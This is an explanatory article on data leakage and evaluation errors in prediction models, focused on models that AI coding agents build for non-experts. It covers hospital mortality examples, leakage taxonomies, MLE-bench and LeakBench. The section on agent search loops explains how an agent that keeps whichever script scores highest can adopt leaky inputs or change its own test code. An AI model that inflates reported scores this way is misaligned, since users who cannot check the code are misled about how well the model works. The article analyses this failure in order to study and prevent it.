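# Data leakage and evaluation mistakes in models built by AI agents for non-experts

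## How a predictive model is tested, and how an AI agent builds one

A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient will die. In machine learning, the program learns its rules from past cases with known outcomes instead of getting them from a programmer. Building a model used to take a specialist, but AI agents, systems that use a large language model to write, run and revise code, now do it for anyone who can upload a table and type a request. They deliver the finished model with a score for how well it predicts. The person who receives that score may know the subject thoroughly but be unable to check the code that produced it. A common cause of wrong scores is data leakage, which occurs when the model or its test receives information it should not have.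 Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

### A hospital table

Suppose that a ward manager wants to know, 24 hours after a patient arrives, how likely that patient is to die in the hospital. The manager has a table of 10,000 past admissions, one per row. The columns give the patient's age, sex, laboratory values, procedures, diagnosis codes and length of stay, and the last column records whether the patient died in the hospital, as 200 did. That proportion is realistic. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on clinical prediction, reports that 2.0% of 430,731 adult admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database from a single medical center, ended in death.

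A model's score on the rows it learned from gives little idea of how it will do on the next patient, because the model has already adapted to those rows. So the builder divides the table into three parts. Candidate models learn from the training data, say 6,000 rows. The builder compares them on another 2,000 rows, the validation data, and keeps the best. The builder leaves the last 2,000 rows, the test data, untouched until that choice is final, then uses them once to score the chosen model. This last score is needed because the builder picked the model for its high validation score, which was partly luck. The amount by which this luck inflates the validation score is called selection bias. The difference between the validation score and the score on data that nobody has used before is called the generalization gap.

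In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note that "validation" has several meanings and propose using "test" only for data that play no role in building the model. Rows used to make any modelling choice count as development data, whatever they are called.

Two thousand test rows contain only about 40 deaths, which is not many to judge a model by. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small table. The builder splits the rows into five parts, trains a model on four of them, scores it on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, and averages the five scores. Each row's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that row. But if the builder does this for thirty candidate models and reports the highest average, that average is a validation score, because it was used to choose the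 model. The builder again needs fresh rows to get an unbiased final score.

The data must also be split so that the test cases differ from the training cases in the same way that future cases will. If a patient has four admissions, with two in the training set and two in the test set, the score partly measures how well the model recognizes patients it was trained on. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases for any claim about new people.

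Prediction time is the moment at which the model must give its answer. Here it is hour 24, and the model may not use anything that enters the record later. In *LeakBench*, the MIMIC-IV task allows the earliest laboratory values, from six hours before admission to 24 hours after it, but not the last laboratory values of the stay, the procedures or the length of stay. A table does not show when each column was filled in, so the builder needs each input's provenance, a record of which source columns it comes from and from what time.

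Specialists miss this too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) studies deaths in intensive care, with predictions made at hour 48. It reports that an audit found the previous version had given the model the total length of the intensive-care stay, which is known only at discharge. Longer stays were associated with death in the data, so this column helped the model with information no doctor could have had at hour 48. The new results replace all the old ones. The paper also drops diagnosis codes, which have no timestamps in MIMIC-IV and which hospitals typically assign at discharge.

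The last part of a test is the score. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is nearly useless for rare outcomes, since a model that predicts survival for everyone on this ward is right 98% of the time. The most common alternative is AUC (AUROC in some papers), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

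A model can have a high AUC and still be hard to use. Suppose the test data hold 40 deaths and 1,960 survivors, and the model ranks 80 of the survivors above all 40 deaths and the other 1,880 below them. Every patient who died outranks 1,880 of the 1,960 survivors, so the AUC is 0.96. Yet a nurse working down the list would meet 80 false alarms before the first patient who died. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is much lower, at about 0.19. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, recall is the share of all deaths that are flagged, and the curve plots precision against recall as more patients are flagged. A random ordering would score about 0.02, the share of patients in the test data who died. Because this baseline depends on how common the outcome is, AUPRC values from different hospitals are not comparable, and *LeakBench*, whose three datasets have outcome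 rates from 0.52% to about 8%, compares them only within a dataset.

### What counts as leakage

Leakage means building or selecting a model with information that would not be available in real use or that comes from the test data. Length of stay is an example of the first kind, and choosing among twenty models by their scores on the test rows is an example of the second. The apparent score is the score with the mistake, and the clean score is the score after the mistake is removed.

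Published definitions of leakage differ in scope. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012), an early formal treatment, defines it as the introduction of information about the target that the modeler could not legitimately use. UCSB Library's teaching page *Data leakage* limits the term to information that is unavailable at prediction time. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) uses a broader definition that includes any spurious relationship between inputs and outcome arising from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. Under this definition, testing a model on the wrong population can also count as leakage.

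Leakage in this sense is unrelated to privacy, unlike a data leak in computer security, which is the escape of confidential records. The ward manager's model could have leakage even if it ran on a computer that no outsider ever touched.

Ordinary overfitting is closer to leakage. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training rows that do not recur in other rows. A sound test exposes this because the training score is high and the test score is low. Leakage spoils the test as well, so the test score stays high and the builder gets no warning. The two categories overlap somewhat, since Kapoor and Narayanan list "no test set" as a type of leakage and also call it a textbook example of overfitting.

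### Three ways of sorting it

The oldest scheme, by Kaufman and colleagues, classifies leakage by which part of the input is illegitimate. The model either uses a feature (an input column) that it should not have, or learns from training examples that it should not have.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups, based on where it arises in the pipeline. The first group covers failures to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, preparing all the data together, selecting features on all the data, and leaving duplicates on both sides. The second group is illegitimate features, which they do not subdivide because judging a feature takes knowledge of the subject. One of their examples is a study that used anti-hypertensive drugs to predict hypertension. The third group covers test data that do not represent the cases of interest, because they are older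 than the training data, come from the same people as the training data, or are a biased sample.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, sorts by the statistical mechanism that sets the size of the error:

- Estimation leakage occurs when the builder computes averages, scales and the like from all the rows. Its bias is of the order of the number of columns divided by the number of rows. With 20 columns and 10,000 rows that ratio is 0.002.
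- Selection leakage occurs when test results guide a choice between candidates. The part due to luck grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks as the table gets longer.
- Memorization leakage occurs when the model trains on copies of the rows that will test it, or on artificial copies of scarce cases. It depends on how many copies there are and on how readily that kind of model stores single rows; an unrestricted decision tree does so far more than logistic regression.
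- Boundary leakage occurs when the split ignores a divide that will exist in use, for instance between past and future patients. Its size depends on how much the world changes across the divide, and random cross-validation cannot reveal it.

Roth derived these classes from experiments and presents them as a proposal. Roth acknowledges at least one hybrid, target encoding, which replaces a category such as "ward 3" with the share of deaths in it. Target encoding on all the rows works by estimation, but it inflates scores as much as selection does, because the replacement number is calculated from the answers.

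Five mistakes with the hospital table show how the schemes overlap:

| Mistake | *Leakage in data mining* | Kapoor and Narayanan | Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay is an input | Illegitimate feature | Illegitimate feature | No class |
| Averages from all 10,000 rows fill the gaps | Illegitimate training example | Preparation on training and test data | Estimation |
| Test scores pick the best of twenty models | Illegitimate training example, loosely | Training and test data not separate | Selection |
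| The same admission sits in training and test data | Illegitimate training example | Duplicates | Memorization |
| The model learns from 2025 and the test uses 2023 | Illegitimate training example | Temporal leakage | Boundary |

Roth calls the three schemes complementary, which is fair for most rows. The first identifies what to remove, the second where in the code to look, and the third how much to worry. The top row is an exception because none of Roth's four classes covers an input from after the prediction time. A ranking of leakage by those classes therefore leaves out the mistake that a ward manager is perhaps best placed to notice.

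### What an agent does with the request

The manager uploads the table and asks for a model that predicts which patients will die. The agent opens the file, lists the columns, and writes a script that fills in missing values, splits the rows into training and validation sets, trains a model and prints a validation score. The request doesn't specify a metric or a prediction time, so the agent has to choose a metric, and either choose a prediction time or proceed without one.

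The agent then works in a loop, and *AIDE* (2025) describes a compact version. AIDE is an open-source agent that treats model building as a search through possible scripts. At each step it writes a new script based on an earlier one and a summary of the attempts so far, runs it, records its score and picks the script to work from next. After the last step it returns the script with the highest score. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a study that visualizes AIDE's runs, explains that each script outputs either an error message or a metric. The agent writes the first five scripts from scratch, then randomly chooses whether to repair a script that failed or improve one that worked. A run in that study has 30 scripts.

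Later agents refine the search without changing its logic. The agent in *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) looks up suitable models on the web, finds the block of code that affects the score most, and tries several rewrites of that block, keeping one only if the score improves. *MLE-STAR* defines the goal as finding the script *s* with the largest score *h*(*s*), where *h*(*s*) includes everything the script does, from splitting the data into training and validation sets to computing the metric on the validation set.

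Each script therefore contains both the model and the code that tests it. A revision can change the model, the split, the preparation of the rows or the choice of columns, but the loop checks only whether the score went up. If the seventh script adds length of stay, the AUC jumps and the search keeps that script as the new best.

AutoML, the older way of building models without a specialist, differs from an AI agent in that engineers write the testing code beforehand. Programs such as Auto-WEKA, TPOT and AutoGluon search a menu of models and settings that their engineers also defined, and they use the same code to split the data and score every candidate. An error in that code would affect all users, but one correction would fix it for all of them. Nam and colleagues consider the fixed menu a weakness, because defining it often takes expertise and it limits what the search can find. But it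 also makes the score more trustworthy, because the search cannot change the code that tests the models.

Fixed code does not prevent leakage through the columns, though. Qlik's *Data leakage*, a help page for a commercial AutoML product, leaves that check to the user, who should ask whether the score is suspiciously high, whether one input matters far more than all the others, and whether the score on held-out rows falls well below the cross-validation score. One of its examples is using the commissions paid on a sale to predict whether the sale will close. An agent may have an advantage here because a language model can read a column's name and work out what it probably means, but whether agents do this has to be measured.

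### MLE-bench and its hidden answers

Much of what researchers know about such agents comes from one benchmark, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 75 competitions chosen from 5,673 completed ones on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution to 22 of the tasks and more than ten hours for 15, excluding the time the models take to train. The agent gets the competition's description and data, works for up to 24 hours and submits a file of predictions. Grading code then compares the predictions with answers the agent did not receive, places the result on the leaderboard of the original human competitors, and awards bronze, silver and gold medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 1,000 teams or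 more, bronze means the top 10%.

Results are usually reported as the share of attempts that win any medal. This was 16.9% for the best agent in the 2024 paper and 70.22% in *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. A medal reflects rank, not necessarily usefulness. In one image contest, 150 teams share a perfect AUC, so a submission with an AUC of 0.99996 wins no medal, as *MLE-World* (2026) points out.

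Kaggle often keeps a contest's test answers secret even after the contest ends, so Chan and colleagues usually had to make new test sets, typically from 10% of the original training rows. Human competitors on Kaggle can often make up to five submissions a day and see a score for each on a public leaderboard, and Chan and colleagues found that some submissions overfit to it. They let their agents check a file's format as often as they like, but don't show them a score. Even if an agent inflates its own validation score, its medal therefore still depends on rows it didn't use in its search for a model.

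*ScienceFlow* uses *U* for the final utility of a solution and *V* for the validation signal that the agent can observe while it works. Because *U* is often unavailable during the run, the agent picks the saved state with the highest *V*. On MLE-bench, someone else computes *U* afterwards. For the ward manager, *U* is the model's performance on next year's patients, and the score that comes with the model is *V*.

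Kapoor and Narayanan also contrast competitions with science. In a competition, an impartial third party holds the test data, whereas a researcher has the whole dataset while building the model, which often leads to leakage. The ward manager is in the researcher's position, with less training. The manager gave the agent all 10,000 rows with their outcomes, so any test set comes from a table the agent had already inspected. The manager could have kept back 2,000 rows before uploading the rest, but someone who has never heard of test data has no reason to do that. Chan and colleagues also chose competitions with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and a stated metric, and the manager's request had none of these.

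Testing on hidden rows does not catch a leaky column that the organizers left in the table, because the hidden rows contain it too. A model that uses the column can still earn a medal with an inflated score. The benchmark's public code repository, *mle bench*, lists such a case among its known issues. In a contest about online requests for free pizza, a column for the giver's username reveals the outcome and makes perfect prediction trivial. The maintainers now think the benchmark should drop that competition.

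## How common leakage is in published research, and how much it inflates scores

Because scientists usually test their own models, their published papers give some idea of how often trained people make these mistakes. An AI agent should be judged against that record rather than perfection. Researchers have also measured how much each mistake inflates a score. The effect ranges from nothing to the entire apparent finding.

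### Counting the affected papers

The usual reference is Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, published in a journal in 2023. It combines 22 existing reviews, across 17 fields, in which researchers had checked machine-learning papers in their own field. Together, the reviews found 294 papers with errors. The 2022 preprint counted 329 papers from 20 reviews, and both totals are still cited.

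Kapoor and Narayanan have since kept a running list online. In May 2024 it stood at 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

That total can't be converted into a rate, because the list gives the number of papers examined for only 20 of the 41 reviews. Of the other 21, seven concern a single paper. One review of legal research contributes 156 affected papers, almost a quarter of the total. In the 20 reviews with both numbers, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Together, these reviews found 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55%, but this share can't be applied to science as a whole, since people probably review a field because they suspect problems there.

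The total may also be too low. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lower bound because fields use different words for the same mistake, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The count also depends on judgment. Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint lists all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging as affected, but the online list includes only 16 of them.

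An error of this kind doesn't prove that a paper's claim is false, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't treat it as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work. Publication in a prestigious journal doesn't offer much protection either. A 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* had over 600 citations before anyone found its leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

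### Four papers on civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed research on civil wars to see how fixing the errors changes results. Political scientists had long studied civil wars with logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight and adds up the results. Some then switched to random forests, which average many decision trees, and to related methods such as AdaBoost. Several papers claimed near-perfect predictions.

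The search covered January 2016 to May 2021 and found 124 papers. Fifteen of them predicted civil war and used separate test data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four appeared in top-10 journals of political science and international relations.

Kapoor and Narayanan trace each error in the appendix to their preprint. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) predicted the outbreak of civil war and reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest. Their test data had 896 rows and 19 outbreaks. More than 95% of the test values were missing, which their paper doesn't mention, and 70 of the 90 input columns were completely empty. Muchlinski's team filled these gaps with software that estimates missing values from the rest of the table. They ran it on the training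 and test rows together and let it use the outcome column. For a test row marked as war, the software therefore filled in values that fitted the wars in the training data, so the model predicted war from values partly derived from the outcome itself.

This mistake helped the random forest most. The filled-in values for war and for peace fell into separate, narrow ranges. A random forest can learn that values within a particular range indicate peace, whereas logistic regression can only learn that war becomes steadily more or less likely as a value rises. Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism on simulated data with one input. They deleted a growing share of the input's values and filled them in by the same method. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more, even though losing data should make prediction harder.

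Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in training data from the first study. Wang's paper was one of two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues, and neither identified the problem.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake when predicting whether a civil war was under way. Their inputs included columns that recorded the outcome under another name, such as a second dataset's count of wars in progress. (This Kaufman is not the one who co-wrote *Leakage in data mining*.)

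The table compares the leading complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression in the same comparison.

| Study | Measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
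| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

After correction, the complex models have no meaningful advantage. Wang's model keeps a lead of 0.01, which disappears when Kapoor and Narayanan train on the years before 1988 and test on the later ones. For the last study, they also tried simply predicting whatever happened in the same country the year before, which is right 97.5% of the time. The original paper had compared its models only with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

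Three of the four papers rely on the same set of filled-in data, so the case counts as two independent mistakes, not four. The corrected scores are also not good estimates of how predictable civil war is. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their version no longer leaks, but that they don't endorse testing on data that are 95% missing.

They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers without the code and data. A non-expert who gets a model from an AI agent may have both, but can't do much with the code.

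### Language models in security research

Leakage doesn't seem to be getting less common with newer methods. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on large language models and computer security, all from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers judged each paper independently, then compared their judgments. They also counted it as leakage when test data had been in a language model's original training data.

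One part of the paper puts the share of studies with leakage at 57%, while the main tally puts it at 65% (47 of 72). Leakage affects the whole study in 15 of the 47 and part of the study in five. The other 27 are only "likely" cases, for instance because the test data were on the internet before the model's training ended. The 20 firmer cases make up 28% of the 72 studies. The researchers behind 10 of the 47 had discussed the problem themselves.

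Evertz and colleagues also found evidence that "likely" may be too strong. They gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 programmers' notes and 100 pieces of code from a public test set called PrimeVul, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, but it does show that public data aren't necessarily memorized.

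To measure how much leakage inflates scores, researchers trained a small code model to spot security flaws, using three datasets, and deliberately added part of the test data to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The score kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

### Brain scans, where some leaks did nothing

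Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) compared several mistakes on the same data in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They used connectomes, which are maps of the connections between brain regions, from four large datasets to predict people's age, attention problems and scores on matrix reasoning, a test of abstract puzzles. They measured prediction performance by *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

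The results below come from their main dataset, which has 424 to 605 participants depending on the outcome.

| | Attention problems | Matrix reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean *r* | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing inputs with all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Repeating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Splitting families between training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
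| Correcting for scanner site with all the data | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Removing the influence of background variables with all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leakage inflated scores most where the scans had almost no real predictive value. Age can be predicted well from the scans, so the scores are similar whether or not test participants are included when choosing inputs. The scans contain almost no information about attention problems, but with so many connections to choose from, some will match attention problems by chance across the whole dataset, test participants included. Picking those connections raised *r* from 0.01 to 0.48. This is the worst kind of error for somebody who wants to know whether an outcome can be predicted at all, because it makes an almost unpredictable outcome look predictable.

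The last row shows that leakage can also lower a score.

The zeros are averages over large samples, and they don't show that those practices are safe. Most participants in the main dataset had no relative in it. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only twins from another dataset, splitting the pairs between training and test data raised *r* by 0.02 to 0.04. In samples of 100 people drawn from the larger datasets, splitting families changed the *r* for matrix reasoning by anything from −0.34 to +0.25, and in samples of 400 by −0.12 to +0.13. A researcher with one small dataset could see a change anywhere in that range.

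In autism research, some published scores are much higher than those from blind tests. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, the best entries in a blind challenge to detect autism from brain scans reached an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 on data from an outside site. Some published studies that add questionnaire data report accuracies of 95% to 100%. These results aren't fully comparable, because accuracy and AUC are different measures and the questionnaire answers may nearly reveal the diagnosis, which would itself be a problem.

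### The same mistakes on 2,047 tables

Brain imaging datasets typically have far more inputs than people. Roth studied more ordinary data, using 2,047 public datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 columns. For each mistake, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice on the same data with the same folds and random numbers, once correctly and once with the mistake. The difference in AUC between the two runs is the effect of the mistake. Changing only the random numbers can move a random forest's AUC by about 0.003, so Roth treats smaller effects as noise.

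| Mistake | Mean change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the columns with all rows | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing the columns with all rows | −0.007 |
| Choosing columns with all rows, in tables with few columns | +0.001 |
| Choosing columns with all rows, in tables with more than one column per ten rows | +0.018 |
| Target encoding with all rows | +0.021 |
| Using test rows to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
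| Picking an algorithm by its test score | +0.013 |
| Picking the best of ten configurations by test score (peeking) | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |
| Ignoring time order (14 datasets with real timestamps) | +0.023 |
| Ignoring groups (one dataset) | +0.01 |

None of the nine preparation conditions that Roth lists as estimation leakage raised the AUC by more than 0.005. Scaling with all the data, which textbooks warn about more than almost anything else, added only 0.005 even in tables cut down to 50 rows.

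This seems to clash with the civil-war case, where preparing all the rows together raised a random forest's score from 0.64 to 0.94. The difference is probably that scaling doesn't use the outcome column. Muchlinski and colleagues let their software use it to fill in missing values, and target encoding uses it by definition. The brain-imaging results fit the same pattern, since choosing inputs requires the outcome and correcting for scanner site does not. Some steps done before the split are therefore harmless and others ruinous, and Roth's zeros don't show that it is safe to fill in missing values using the outcome.

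Peeking inflated the score in 92% of the datasets. The gain grew with the number of configurations compared, from zero with one or two to 0.022 with five, 0.040 with ten and 0.044 with 19. Part of the gain is legitimate, because the correct run picked a configuration at random, while the peeking run sometimes picked one that really was better. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at around 2,000 rows but only 10% at 10,000 rows.

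**Seed picking** means training the same model several times with different random numbers and reporting the best result. The +0.045 figure is probably high. In a second experiment, random forests gained 0.016 from picking the best of ten seeds and 0.026 from the best of 100. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it produces the same model every time. The gain comes entirely from luck and shrinks to about 0.005 in tables of 10,000 rows. Roth's estimate of how much luck contributes to peeking relies on the larger seed effects, so it would be lower if the smaller ones are more accurate.

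Roth measured the effect of time order by comparing random splits with splits that train on the past and test on the future, with equal amounts of training data. Random splits did not raise scores in 92 datasets of currency prices, where the past should be of little help. In the 14 datasets with real timestamps, they raised scores by 0.023 on average. That average is imprecise, since the effect for credit-card fraud alone was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on the full 284,000.

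For duplicated rows, Roth breaks the results down by model type and reports them as *d*<sub>z</sub>, the mean change in AUC divided by the standard deviation of that change across datasets. A high value means the inflation is consistent, not necessarily large. The columns give the share of duplicated rows.

| Model | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
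| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The models near the bottom are better at memorizing single rows. K-nearest neighbors predicts from the most similar stored cases, and the case most similar to a duplicated test row is its own copy. For models that memorize easily, 10% duplication adds between 0.013 and 0.026 to AUC. At 30%, a decision tree gains 0.064 more than logistic regression does. Duplicates can therefore change which model scores highest, as well as raise scores.

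A related practice is to multiply the rare cases, such as the 200 deaths in the ward manager's table, so that the model trains on more of them. In small tables, this had the largest effect of any mistake in the study. It added 0.247 to the AUC at 50 rows and 0.069 at 2,000.

When Roth combined four mistakes, their total effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 92% of the datasets, and usually far smaller.

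### Why the margin of error is too small

Researchers often report a range with a score, such as an AUC of 0.85 with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.88. A common way to calculate this range is to take the average of the five cross-validation scores, plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by the square root of five. Roth set aside half of each dataset, calculated this interval on the other half, and checked whether it contained the score on the rows set aside. The interval contained that score only 55% of the time, and the rate was no higher for large datasets than for small ones.

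The formula treats the five scores as independent, but any two of the five models share most of their training rows. Five scores are also too few to give a reliable standard deviation. Correcting for the small number of scores raised the share to 70%. Leaving out the division by the square root of five instead raised it to about 87%, and Roth recommends this wider interval. If the five scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, the usual margin is ±0.026 and the wider one is ±0.059.

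The 55% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the score on the other half is uncertain too. If both halves are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval would contain the second score only about 83% of the time. The observed 55% is still almost 30 percentage points below that.

Kapoor and Narayanan found that nine of the 12 civil-war papers they reviewed compared models without a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. Another of the 12, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC.

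### How far Roth's numbers reach

Roth is the only study in the group that compares so many mistakes on one scale, so its limits matter. Its sole author also develops software meant to prevent these errors, and the raw results were not public as of May 2026. However, Roth split the datasets into two halves at the start, and every effect that could be tested on the second half also appeared there.

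The datasets are mostly clean public benchmarks. Roth says they don't represent medical records, financial time series or the logs of working systems. The experiments mostly treat rows as independent, but the ward manager's rows aren't independent if patients return. In data with repeated patients or a trend over time, the "correct" run's score may already be inflated, which would make the measured effect of a further mistake too small. Roth also planted the mistakes deliberately, and a mistake someone makes by accident in their code could have a larger or smaller effect.

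Roth gives no average for inputs like length of stay. Such an input could add almost nothing or make the prediction perfect, depending on what it records. In the civil-war data of Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, correcting the analysis lowered AdaBoost's accuracy by only 0.016, but its error rate rose from 1.0% to 2.6%.

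## Inputs that would not be known when the prediction is made

*Nonlinear Association of Length of Stay with In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) covers 249,507 American hospital stays by people aged 60 or over with Alzheimer's disease. About 5% of the stays ended in death. The share was 13.0% for stays of no more than one day, fell to 3.5% for stays of four to six days, and rose to 7.8% for stays of 22 days or longer.

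Very short stays are often short because the patient died. Complications accumulate over long stays. Pressure ulcers were involved in 13.7% of stays of 25 days or more, compared with 5.7% of stays of five days or less. A column with the final length of stay therefore contains information about how the stay went and how it ended.

Alkam and colleagues trained models with and without length of stay, number of procedures and total charges. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, adding these columns raised the AUC from 0.780 to 0.828 and the AUPRC from 0.180 to 0.329. Logistic regression improved much less (AUC from 0.776 to 0.784, AUPRC from 0.175 to 0.193), probably because it can't fit a risk that falls and then rises. They conclude that this information improves the assessment of patients as a stay goes on, but the columns hold final totals, which don't exist until the stay is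 over.

The same column, length of stay, can be a proper input for another question. *Performance of in-hospital mortality prediction models for acute hospitalization* uses it in a Japanese model for comparing hospitals after the fact. In that model, the odds of death were 4.35 times as high for stays of 30 days or more as for stays under 10 days. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* uses length of stay at discharge from intensive care, when it is already known, to predict whether a patient will be back within 72 hours.

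Choosing inputs by validation score gives no reason to exclude length of stay, because the validation rows contain it too and it improves the predictions there. Forward selection, for example, starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the column that raises the validation score most, stopping when no column raises it. The improvement disappears only when the model is used on patients still in the hospital, whose length of stay is not yet known.

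### The availability rule

*LeakBench*, the benchmark of clinical prediction agents, states the requirement in a form that a program can apply. Each task has a prediction time *t*<sub>pred</sub>, and each input *j* has a time *t*<sub>j</sub> at which its value becomes available. The input's availability *A*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if *t*<sub>j</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>pred</sub> and 0 otherwise. If the agent computes an input from other columns, its availability is the lowest among its sources:

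*A*<sub>derived</sub> = min(*A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>, …)

An input calculated from several sources cannot be used if any of them only becomes known after the prediction time. For a prediction made on the ward at hour 24, the first sodium value divided by the patient's age is allowed, since both numbers are already in the record. Procedures per day is not allowed, and neither is a "risk score" that combines age, the first sodium value and length of stay. An input with no record of its sources is treated as unavailable. *RelAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that builds inputs by querying a database, is slightly stricter and allows only records dated strictly before the prediction time.

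The arithmetic is trivial, but finding *t*<sub>j</sub> takes work. Ghani, Walsh and Wang point out in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* that an event may happen today and reach the database a week, a month or a year later. A table assembled afterwards still shows the event under today's date. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) using the time when the record system stored a value.

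One group of researchers studied diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalize after discharge. Using only these codes from MIMIC-IV, they predicted death in the hospital with an AUC of 0.976. Some of the most influential codes were for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. They also reviewed widely cited prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV and its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

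That is a fair human baseline for this mistake, at least in one much-used source of data, but the mistake also occurs elsewhere. Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, rated all 13 reports they found at high risk of bias, and inputs from after the prediction time were a main reason. Many of the models were meant for use when a nurse inserts the catheter, yet one of their most common inputs was how long the catheter stayed in. A standard question for reviewers, included in the PROBAST+AI checklist, is whether each input was available at the intended time of prediction, as *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients* describes.

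Some columns are safe to use at first but are later updated with information that would not be known when the prediction is made. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, examined 675 late-stage cancer trials in a public registry to predict which would be completed. For a trial that stopped early, the registry's enrollment figure is the number of patients who had joined before it stopped, so the column partly gives away the answer, even though enrollment looks like part of a trial's design. Somebody has to compare the current entry with its older versions to find this, because the column's name and place in the table would not reveal it.

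Many hospital records flag whether a diagnosis was present on admission, but the flag may not show whether the diagnosis was available to a model at that time. Ramadan and colleagues note that American coders assign the flag after they have assigned the diagnosis code. The illness was not yet entered in the record at admission, even though the patient already had it.

### What agents chose

*LeakBench* tests agents on three sets of admissions. In each, the agent chooses the inputs for a model that predicts death in the hospital.

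| Data | Admissions | Deaths | Prediction time | Late inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, several hospitals | Generated by a program | About 8% | Admission | Complications that arose during the stay, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, one hospital | 430,731 | 2.0% | Hour 24 | Laboratory values from the whole stay, procedures, length of stay |
| Chinese records, 12 hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

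The researchers know which inputs leak in the synthetic data because they wrote the program that generates those inputs from the outcome. They set the strength of the leak to match an earlier study of real deaths, in which late inputs raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. For the two real datasets, they decided which columns were late, and no independent clinicians have checked those decisions. The Chinese data also rely on present-on-admission flags. If coders there also add the flags after discharge, some inputs that count as clean in the benchmark would break the storage-time rule.

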